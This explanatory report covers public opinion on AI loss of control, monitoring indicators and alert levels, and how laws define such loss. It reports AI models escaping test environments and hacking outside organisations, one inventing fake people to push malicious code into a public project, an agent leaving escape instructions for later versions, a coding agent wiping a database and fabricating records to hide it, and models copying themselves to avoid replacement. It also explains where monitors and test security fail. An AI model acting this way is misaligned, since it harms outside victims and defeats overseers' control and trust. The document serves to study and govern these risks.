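In the 1980s, many British scientists hoped that teaching people more science would make them more supportive of it. Sociologists of science called this the deficit model in order to criticise it. The best-known case is Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, after fallout from the 1986 Chernobyl accident contaminated their hills. Government scientists relied on research into lowland clay soils and expected restrictions on selling sheep to last about three weeks, but in the peaty soil of the hills radioactive caesium kept passing into the grass for years. The scientists had also ignored what the farmers knew about grazing there. A leaflet about caesium would not have restored the farmers' trust, because they doubted the scientists' judgment.

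Critics of the model therefore object that people assess the source of a claim as well as the claim, and sometimes know things that experts don't. They reject the model as a general account of disagreement but accept that people can be misinformed. The British parliamentarians who thought an engineer must have programmed an AI system's bad behaviour, for example, had made a factual error that a briefing could correct.

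Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes power from people for leaving out how people would interpret what was happening and resist it. He gives the example of a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. He expects reactions to AI to depend similarly on what people take it to mean, as well as on what it does.

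Another difficulty with the deficit model is that different kinds of information can shift opinion in different directions. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in the summer round of a survey of American adults, 54% of those who had not used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. Using AI may have reassured the frequent users, or people who already liked AI may have used it more. If experience does reassure people, someone could learn more about AI by using it and become less worried about losing control of it.

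Frequent use of AI doesn't seem to teach people much about it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey in which people judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, about what guessing would produce if everyone had to choose an answer. Daily users scored 49%, although 82% of them said they understood the basics of how AI works. They were also about as likely as adults overall to be worried about AI (48% compared with half).

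### An evening at Harvard

The most direct test of whether an explanation changes people's estimates took place on 11 March 2026 at Harvard, where Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and Greg Kestin asked the audience the same questions before and after. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, answered Kestin's questions and objections for another 35, and then took questions from the audience. Kestin objected, for example, that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI.

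About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Their mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change, because the answer ranges in the middle of the scale were 20 points wide and a few people crossing a boundary could move the median a long way.

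The change depended on how much people had already heard about the arguments. The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

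The deficit model could explain why the people with the most to learn changed their minds most, but not why newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the talk. If ignorance had been keeping the newcomers' estimates down, they should have started lower than the experts and then caught up. Instead, the talk left newcomers more worried than people who knew the subject well. Newcomers also became much more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares see the extra confidence as a sign that people had really revised their beliefs, but a persuasive speaker would also produce it, whether or not he was right.

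The fall among experts is much weaker evidence because it is based on only two people. Everyone in the room had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, so the pattern might not appear among people with no interest in the subject.

The study also had no control group. Soares, who gave the hour-long talk and co-authored the study, obviously hoped people would raise their estimates, and some may have done so for that reason, although the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey, and if they were less impressed than the rest, the average change is too high. A simple improvement would have been to give a random half of the audience the second survey before the talk.

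Experiments that assigned people at random have found little effect on opinion. Hoes and Gilardi's news items about extinction shifted opinion only slightly, and Field's short passages did not reliably shift it. Both tests used text, and a conversation may persuade people more. ControlAI's briefings of British politicians suggest this, but they had no comparison group. None of these tests measured whether a message brought two groups' views closer together.

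### What three organisations disclosed

In July and August 2026, two AI companies and a government institute disclosed that models had attacked outsiders during tests of the models' hacking abilities. These attacks were the first prominent real-world examples that anyone could show to a sceptic.

OpenAI went first, saying on 21 July that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased, more advanced one, had broken out of a sealed test environment and onto the internet. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment, launched their own hack* (2026), the models had identified Hugging Face as a likely source of material that would help them complete the test. Hugging Face had announced a week before OpenAI's statement that it had been hacked, without saying where the attack came from.

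Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own test runs. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Two of the organisations had not noticed. The models' task was to find hidden information in a fictional scenario. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

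The third disclosure came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a single cybersecurity test. In ten of them, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but wrote that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that the outcome had depended on people being vigilant.

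### What each group made of it

Most of the responses fitted what each group already wanted. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business is sharing open-source models, said the attack "proves a point we've long believed", that safety will come from open collaboration, not from a single company working in secret. OpenAI's first conclusion was that security and safety must keep pace with capabilities, which an AI company can accept without slowing down. A week later, more than a thousand employees of AI companies began signing *Pacing the Frontier*. In late August, over a hundred technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a different letter urging governments and businesses to defend themselves together against AI-related cyber threats, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, and 100 Other Companies Call For Action* (2026).

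State attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection and other laws, treated the attack on Hugging Face as a company's wrongdoing. On 3 August, Brenna Bird of Iowa, a Republican, and colleagues from 14 other states demanded that OpenAI preserve its records. Their letter accused it of "unprecedented and alarming misconduct", according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Bird's announcement, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026), says that OpenAI "unleashed" the model without reasonable controls. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. In November, California's Rob Bonta, a Democrat, sued OpenAI, accusing it of obstructing the state's investigation and lacking proper safeguards, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking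 spree* (2026). Officials from both parties could act quickly because they needed neither a new law nor a view about superintelligence to treat the attack this way.

The incidents' effect on members of Congress is harder to judge, because their widespread calls for urgent action came in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and not straight after the disclosures. An insider's warning may have persuaded members more than the attack did, or the attack may have made them ready to believe him.

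The White House showed little sign of changing its mind. In June, before any of the disclosures, President Trump signed an order asking companies to submit models for government evaluation before release, ABC News reported. The voluntary review the government introduced in August appears to continue that policy, and in September Trump was still dismissing the need for other guardrails.

The clearest changes of mind were at the organisations that had run the tests. Anthropic halted all of its cybersecurity evaluations while it investigated. AISI had given models open internet access because it judged the risk acceptable for earlier generations, and it admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It now requires staff to justify such access each time, and is building monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test. AISI's staff, who are among the best-informed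 people in the world on this subject, wrote that the behaviour was more severe than they had anticipated. Incidents can therefore teach experts as well as the public, which the deficit model tends to overlook.

### Polls before and after

To measure a change in public opinion, pollsters must ask the same question before and after. The AP-NORC, CBS News and Quinnipiac polls of September 2026 show what Americans thought after the disclosures, but a single result cannot show that anyone changed their mind. Three other projects have asked the same questions more than once, including a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that survey's results.

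| Project and answer | Earlier result | 2026 result | Latest interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg: AI's effect on the country will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% | 16 June–19 July |
| Annenberg: government has done too little to regulate AI | 65% (February–March 2026) | 68% | 16 June–19 July |
| Annenberg: opposed to new data centres nearby | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% | 16 June–19 July |
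| Rutgers: angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% | 5 July–1 August |
| Rutgers: confident that AI will act in the public interest | About 46% (late 2024) | 46% | 5 July–1 August |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% | 2026 |
| Gallup: trust businesses to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% | 2026 |

None of these comparisons can isolate the effect of the incidents. Annenberg finished interviewing two days before OpenAI's disclosure, so its figures show only how opinion was moving beforehand. They are a useful baseline because 1,241 people took part in both rounds. Over the four months between rounds, changes in people's general expectations of AI and in their views on regulation were too small to distinguish from chance. A large shift on the same questions in a later poll would therefore be hard to attribute to an existing trend.

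Opposition to local data centres rose quickly, by 12 points, which is well outside the margin of error, while opinion of AI in general barely moved. Annenberg's survey doesn't establish why opposition rose. But people might have to live beside a data centre, so their interests explain the difference more easily than new information about what AI can do.

The Rutgers interviews overlapped with the disclosures. Twelve of the 28 interview days fell on or after 21 July, and the last two came after Anthropic's announcement. The incidents may have contributed to the rise in anger, but that rise is measured over almost two years, during which AI also spread through workplaces and the news. Rutgers surveyed online volunteers and weighted the sample to match the population, so small changes are less reliable than they would be in a random sample.

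In Gallup's polling, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39%. These results show that opinion can move this much without a famous incident, but they are yearly, so they can't link a change to a particular month. The latest rise was steepest among people under 30 (from 36% to 47%), who also became much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Worry about work may account for much of the rise.

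The Rutgers figures on confidence are the best evidence against the idea that people change their minds about AI simply because they learn more about it. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of people confident that AI would act in the public interest hardly changed overall, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The president's party was more confident both times, first under Joe Biden and then under Trump. It is hard to think of a fact about AI that would reassure Republicans and alarm Democrats to about the same degree, so party loyalty is a more likely cause, though Rutgers did not test this. Most people in both parties still wanted strict regulation (62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans), so loyalty probably affected their trust in AI more than the policy they preferred.

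All of these repeated questions are about AI in general or its effects on daily life. Rutgers asked about something close to passive loss of control, but reports only the 2026 answers. Fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on matters such as a loan, parole or priority for a medical procedure.

### Loss of control or poor test security

People who accept the same facts can still disagree about whether the incidents were early signs of losing control of AI or failures of test security, in which organisations gave powerful hacking tools a target and left a gap in their security.

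Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Uuk and colleagues define loss of control in terms of developers' ability to predict and steer a system, and the incidents clearly meet that definition. Under Apollo Research's scheme, they look like only deviations, because the damage was small and people could contain it. Whether they meet IST's definition is less certain. AISI could still constrain its agents, since it stopped every run within an hour of the alert. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its agent too, but it reportedly did not know for about a week that it needed to.

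Security failures explain how the models reached outsiders. The connection at Anthropic was a mistake, but AISI made its connection deliberately and also switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. AISI stresses that its agents did not escape from anything. Some of AISI's instructions also contained errors that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Kok Tin Gan, a cybersecurity executive, told Chan that nobody should be surprised when an AI system with a goal and a free choice of methods goes beyond what people intended.

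Some models attacked while others held back. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (about 3%). The comparison is rough because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. CyberScoop also reports differences among three Anthropic models. Opus 4.7 recognised that the systems it was attacking were real and carried on. Mythos 5 noticed signs that it was on the open internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the system's date was in 2026. The newest of the three stopped once it had concluded that its target was real. All three had an open connection, so the connection can't explain why they behaved differently.

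Believing that everything was simulated would partly excuse the models, if they had good reasons to believe it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested whether they did by recreating the situation for AISI (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed a similar but weaker pattern. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that nothing is real.

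Anthropic is more careful about drawing conclusions from recreated situations. In its own version of the test, its newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates that Anthropic called concerning. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave towards real people. Anthropic's caution is reasonable for estimating how often a model would do harm in ordinary use, but it is a weaker reason for doubting that the models were at fault in July, when the targets were real.

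The organisations now blame both causes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers misalignment in training and the safeguards on internal tests. AISI (2026) argues that a test environment must prevent harm however a model behaves, and investigates the model's behaviour as a separate failure. This account is the most convincing, because better security would have protected the victims, but the same models would still have been inclined to attack. The incidents were minor losses of control, but they are good evidence of behaviour that could lead to a serious one.

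### How to find out

Testers could decide between the two readings by giving successive models the same difficult tasks in a properly sealed environment and counting attempts to go beyond the limits, including failed ones. Poor test design was the main problem if attempts almost disappear once the instructions are clear and the task is solvable, but not if they continue. The models would have to be unable to tell that the targets were simulated, which is difficult to arrange. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues record a broader proposal by Reiner and Shanahan in IST's survey report, which is that independent testing could resolve security practitioners' disagreement over whether a loss of control would be visible before it mattered.

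Researchers could also still study whether the incidents changed people's minds. Rutgers could compare the people it interviewed before 21 July with those it interviewed afterwards, if the two groups were otherwise alike. Annenberg could ask its panel the same questions again. IST could do the same with its security practitioners, who estimated how likely AI is to operate outside human control before the disclosures. A change in answers would not prove that the July attack was the cause, because Coxon's resignation and the autumn's mathematical breakthroughs came later and could also have changed opinions.

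An experiment could separate the effect of a briefing from the effect of the news. Researchers might recruit 200 congressional aides, brief a randomly chosen half of them in January and the rest in March, and survey everyone in February. Both halves would have followed the same news, so any difference between them should come from the briefing. The researchers should also assign briefers at random, so that some aides hear the same facts from a company researcher, some from a campaigner and some from a government scientist. AI researchers would answer the same questions for comparison.

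If briefed aides gave estimates much closer to the researchers' than unbriefed aides did, no matter who briefed them, ignorance would explain much of the gap. If the effect depended on who briefed them, distrust would be the better explanation. The aides might also come to agree with the researchers about the probability and still prefer a different response, as the engineers and councillors do in the example of the port. The remaining disagreement would then be about how much risk to accept, which more information about AI would not resolve.

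## Effects on monitoring

People who disagree about how much risk to accept, or about what loss of control means, will also disagree about what to watch for, who should report it and when to act. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project funded by the UK's AISI, counted more than 300 reported cases in July 2026 of AI systems escaping their users' control, lying, ignoring instructions or acting harmfully, nearly twice as many as in June, according to the OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). Apollo Research's scheme would probably count none for that month, because no known incident came near its threshold of about $1.4 billion in damage. An official who relies on the Observatory's count would want an emergency plan, while one who relies on Apollo's scheme might see no need for one.

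### Signs expected and signs observed

IST's proposal adapts Indications and Warning, a method that American intelligence agencies developed after the Second World War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. Specialists first list indicators, which are behaviours that could lead to a loss of control. Analysts then look for indications, which are documented cases of those behaviours, and compare them with a scale of alert levels.

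For example, an AI system making network connections that nobody authorised is an indicator. AISI's security monitoring detected an indication on the morning of 28 July 2026, when data was leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

People can use this method without agreeing on how likely a loss of control is. Two officials who put the chance at 1% and 50% can still agree on whether a model disabled its shutdown script, though they do have to agree that this sign is worth watching for.

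Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators. The examples below are theirs, except the one for unauthorised resource acquisition, which comes from Verma and Tkeshelashvili's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

| Indicator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to cooperate | A model overwrote its new instructions to keep its old goals |
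| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | Models learned to target easily influenced users and behave properly with the rest |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs | GPT-4 told a worker it had poor eyesight, to get help with a test that keeps out bots |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Models that expected to be replaced sometimes copied themselves to external servers |
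| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, money or help beyond set limits | Mythos Preview searched for login details and widened its permissions |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that only looked right in training | A game-playing agent ran to where the coins used to be and ignored the coins |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe in use | User ratings can reward persuasive answers over true ones |

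The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) February report says that all seven indicators had already appeared, but it lists none of its 11 cases under unauthorised resource acquisition. Verma and Tkeshelashvili supplied an example in April. According to IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), this was the indicator that all the incidents in July had in common. This suggests that specialists can choose some useful signs in advance, although listing this one did not prevent the incidents.

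### The alert levels

The scale has six levels, shown here with slightly shortened criteria.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs observed in research, testing or ordinary use |
| 1, low | Signs observed only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in production (real use), or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; signs becoming more frequent or sophisticated |
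| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems actively undermining safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrective measures ineffective and harm on a large scale; or a system successfully pursuing its own goals, with effects spreading through critical infrastructure |

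In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues took no formal position on the current level, which they considered outside the scope of their research. However, their evidence rules out levels 0 and 1, because one of their cases happened in ordinary use. In that case, a coding agent wiped a company's production database, then invented more than 4,000 user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed it was irreversible.

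That case also shows how ambiguous the scale is. IST found three indicators, concealment and real harm, all of which are criteria for level 4. Yet it describes the event as isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like level 2. The published criteria are joined by semicolons and "and/or", so it is unclear whether an event must meet all of them or only one.

Ritika Verma gave a simpler test in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026). She said the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. By that test, the deleted database was below level 4. But a case with many alarming signs may be easy to stop, so it would be clearer to rate the number of signs and the chance of recovery separately.

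In August, the Institute for Security and Technology placed the July incidents at level 2 because they had moved from test environments into production systems and pointed to the same indicator. It also found unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation together in AISI's most serious case. Finding three indicators in one case is a criterion for level 4, and the article doesn't explain why the lower level applies.

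### One event at three levels: an illustration

As an illustration, the comparison below applies IST's published criteria to AISI's most serious case, in which an agent invented people to get malicious code into a public software project. Neither IST nor the organisations involved have made this comparison.

| Who assigns the level | Level | Reasoning | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer | 1 | It was a test, with safety filters off, in a configuration no customer can buy | Repair the test environment and keep to the release schedule |
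| An official | 2 | The agent targeted real people outside the test | Ask every developer to search its records and warn possible victims |
| A stricter official | 4 | One case combined three indicators with deliberate concealment | Suspend all tests that have internet access |

The developer uses "production" to refer to the model, which was not in ordinary use, while the first official uses it to refer to the software project, which was. AISI, which is part of the British government, took the developer's side, writing that the incident happened "in a controlled evaluation, not in ordinary use".

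Level 2 seems the better reading, because level 1 covers only signs confined to research, and the project's maintainer was not part of any research. If the developer's reading prevails and is wrong, other victims may never find out. The response suggested by level 2 here is to search old records, which is how Anthropic discovered its own models' intrusions after OpenAI's disclosure. If the stricter official is wrong, the suspension could halt tests that reveal this behaviour before a model's release.

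IST's scale doesn't attach any action to a level, so the three could even agree on the number and still respond differently.

### Who sees the signs first

Officials watching for loss of control of AI depend mostly on records that AI companies hold, whereas American analysts during the Cold War could photograph Soviet missile sites without asking permission.

OpenAI called the attack on Hugging Face "unprecedented" (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*). But state attorneys general cited reports of several earlier "red flags" inside the company (digitalspirits, 2026, *What Makes a Warning Shot?*). One agent had left instructions telling future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's infrastructure. In another case, described by the Institute for Security and Technology, an internal model was told to post its results only on the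 company's messaging system, but spent about an hour looking for a way out of its test environment so that it could post them publicly.

Both cases would count as indications under IST's method, but an outside analyst could not have recorded them without OpenAI's help. A developer that considers such behaviour an ordinary software fault has little reason to tell anyone.

Developers also miss incidents. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 hacked outside systems during a test in January 2026, but Anthropic missed this in a company-wide review and did not discover it until August, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. AISI's agents took unauthorised actions from 25 July, three days before the alert. AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran, so it caught them through its general security monitoring.

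The Loss of Control Observatory avoids relying on companies by collecting reports that users post on X. Eastern Eye (2026) reported that it had recorded more than 1,600 incidents so far that year. Software developers posted most of them, and the Observatory thinks it is missing many more. The jump in July may partly be because publicity about OpenAI and Anthropic made people more likely to report similar behaviour. This method is better at finding misbehaving coding agents than failures of oversight in public services, because people may not know that AI was involved when a system wrongly rejects their benefit claim.

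Pre-release tests alone can't fill the gap. Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Verma and Tkeshelashvili therefore want developers to release models in stages, monitor them live and regularly reconsider whether to keep running them. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of the model, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use.

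### Preparing with and without a shared definition

RAND's proposals start from the lack of a shared understanding. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. There were also no clear thresholds for an emergency response. Their proposals cover three stages:

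- **Detection:** governments, developers and others agree on a definition and on criteria for recognising a loss of control, while researchers improve tests and governments track computing resources.
- **Escalation:** developers write procedures for raising the alarm and rehearse them, while governments consider compulsory reporting and protect whistleblowers.
- **Containment:** developers prepare fast, flexible measures, because firewalls and malware detection may not be enough.

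Somani and colleagues treat a shared definition of loss of control as something governments and developers can achieve, and much else depends on it. Without one, a company can rehearse a shutdown but can't reliably report a loss of control. Existing definitions differ so much that waiting for full agreement would be a mistake.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research try to work around the disagreement. They note that even the leading companies measure dangerous capabilities differently. One of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Google DeepMind's nearest equivalent was whether a model had substantially accelerated AI progress. Stix and colleagues therefore suggest restricting where and for what people use an AI system, which tools it can reach, and what it may do with them. A system that translates old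 military documents needs fewer restrictions than one that helps choose targets, even if both use the same model.

AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools. Under Apollo's approach, staff would have asked whether the task required internet access and, if so, allowed downloads from approved sites but no posting. That would probably have prevented the fake identities, whatever anyone believed about the model's motives. It would have helped Anthropic less, because its test environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

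This approach needs less agreement than RAND's, but people must still agree on which uses are high-stakes and which permissions are necessary. Stix and colleagues also expect commercial and military pressure to weaken the limits over time. For that stage, they recommend modelling specific threats, strict testing, monitoring by people and AI, and emergency plans that governments can carry out quickly.

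Stix and colleagues think these safeguards will have to be permanent, because nobody can rule out a malfunction and a sufficiently capable system with wide access would probably cause a loss of control eventually. That could take a long time, however. If the chance were 0.1% a year, it would be about 1% over ten years and 63% over a thousand. They don't estimate the yearly chance, so their argument supports continuous monitoring more than it supports expecting a disaster soon.

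A third proposal, in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* by Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University, matches the response to the cause of the incident. For accidental incidents, such as trading agents interacting too fast for anyone to follow, he recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls sharply. For adversarial incidents, in which an AI system deliberately resists people, officials would authorise increasingly drastic steps, from isolating the system to cutting off electricity.

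RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises suggest that identifying the cause may be the hardest part of monitoring. Smith and colleagues report that participants wanted incompatible responses to a cyberattack depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. Participants learned the cause only in the second round, set about a week later. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, so it is most useful once someone has worked out what is happening. IST's alert levels don't identify a cause either.

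### Gradual loss of control

IST's seven indicators all describe what an AI system does, so they leave out what people stop doing. If officials in a welfare office stopped reading an AI system's decisions, the system could still show none of the seven indicators. The office would then be at level 0 even after its staff had lost the ability to check a claim.

IST's Mariami Tkeshelashvili said in the *Q&A* that the most dangerous scenario is losing control too gradually to notice. But the drift indicator covers gradual change in a model, not in the people using it. Specialists in AI models naturally choose signs that appear in models. A social worker or an auditor might instead track how often officials overrule the system, how long they spend on each case, and whether they could still do the work without it.

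Gruetzemacher lists overdependence on AI among his accidental incidents, but his remedy, a circuit breaker, suits it poorly. A circuit breaker works only if people can stop the system and soon restart it safely. That may be possible in a market, but not in a welfare office whose staff no longer know how to assess claims.

A low level can also mean that nobody is looking for signs. Level 0 requires only that nobody has observed one, so a government that monitors nothing would meet it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues give the example of an AI system that distributes humanitarian aid and puts fast delivery ahead of helping people who are hard to reach. In a country with few auditors, this could go unnoticed for a long time.

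### False alarms and delay

A sensitive monitor catches more attempts to escape control but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a month and try to break out of their limits in ten of them. The company can choose between two monitors:

| | Sensitive monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts caught | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless tasks flagged | About 1,000 | About 10 |
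| Share of alarms that are real | Under 1% | One third |

If checking an alarm takes ten minutes, the sensitive monitor creates about 168 hours of work a month, roughly one full-time job. A large AI company can easily afford that. A government could not shut down a data centre a thousand times a month to catch nine real cases, and officials would probably stop responding after a few false alarms. Stix and colleagues also worry about "crying wolf", and think that calling minor failures "loss of control" would make people sceptical of the serious threat.

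Waiting for stronger evidence also carries risks. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) cites Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions by the intruding agent over four and a half days, or around 160 an hour. At that rate, a committee that met the next morning would have been nearly 4,000 actions behind. IST's February report acknowledges that by level 4 people may already be using the dangerous systems widely, and that there may be too little time to intervene after detection.

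The evidence required before responding should therefore depend on how much harm or disruption the response could cause. Pausing one test causes little disruption and is easy to undo, so software can do it on weak evidence, without waiting for a meeting. Disconnecting a company's computers needs better evidence and a named person with the authority to order it. Cutting power to a region could kill people and should require very strong evidence. Officials would have to set these thresholds before a crisis, as officials wanted to do in the European exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe.

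An automatic pause would also make disagreements about the alert level less important. The developer and the official in the illustration could dispute whether an event was level 1 or level 2 after the pause had stopped it.

### What governments and companies have adopted

IST's February report and its April and August articles do not name any government or company that uses its alert levels, and IST carried out the published assessments itself. Governments and companies have adopted separate measures that cover parts of the same problem.

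In September 2025, Google DeepMind updated its safety framework to address models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down, as Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note. Anthropic added its 24-hour review, and AISI is introducing live monitoring of its tests. Some laws and codes make developers assess or report the risk of losing control. In China, TC260, a national standards committee, added "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle in the 2025 update of its safety framework, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A principle like this sets a goal without specifying which signs should trigger a response.

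## Effects on regulation and on spending for safeguards

A law has to define "loss of control" as something that a company can report and an official can check, and legislators have done this in incompatible ways. Stix and colleagues found that the definitions in the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers differ on whether people can regain control afterwards, even though both came out of broad consultation. Definitions from other industries are little help. In aviation, the phrase can mean that an aircraft has left its intended flight path, and in cybersecurity that someone has accessed personal data without permission.

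### What the laws count

The broadest of the main legal texts is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal dated 29 September 2025. It lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which counts as a "loss-of-control scenario". They include subverting a shutdown mechanism, deviating from operators' rules and operating "beyond the scope intended" by people. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that replies in French after being instructed to answer in English.

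The bill would fine developers of very large models at least $1 million a day if they refuse to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. This definition doesn't affect the fines, but it does affect the programme's estimate of how likely each model is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes any loss-of-control scenario. Nearly every model sometimes breaks a rule, so the estimate would be close to 100% for all of them and would not help Congress tell dangerous models from ones that merely make mistakes.

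The narrowest text is a California law, *California SB 53* (2025). It requires developers of frontier models to report a loss of control to the state only if it causes death or bodily injury. They have 15 days to do so, but must alert an authority within 24 hours if they discover an imminent danger to life. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get round monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

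California's legislators deliberately narrowed the reporting duty. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Another Assembly analysis describes earlier amendments that would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down in an emergency. The enacted law does not require developers to publish this. A narrow duty saves officials from thousands of trivial reports, but it also means that developers need not report a harmless escape, which would be the most useful kind of warning. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

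The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Companies that sign must assess this risk before they release a model. They must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face 12 days before that date.

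The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that two members of the US House introduced in July, provides a fourth definition. Under it, people lose control when a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

### An agent that people stop at once

Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to compare suppliers' prices. The agent finds a password in a shared folder and uses it to open the payroll system, which nobody meant it to access. Monitoring software cuts it off within seconds, before it has read or changed anything.

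The table applies each text to this agent and to the attack on Hugging Face. These are interpretations of the wording, and a court could disagree.

| Text | Status | The wholesaler's agent | The attack on Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Proposed | Loss of control, because the agent went beyond its intended scope | Loss of control, for the same reason |
| California's SB 53 | Law | Not reportable, because nobody was hurt | Probably not reportable, for the same reason |
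| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Probably not, because people could still shut it down | Probably, and perhaps reportable within five days as a cyberattack |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Probably not, because it was still pursuing the goal it had been given | Unclear, because it began in a test |

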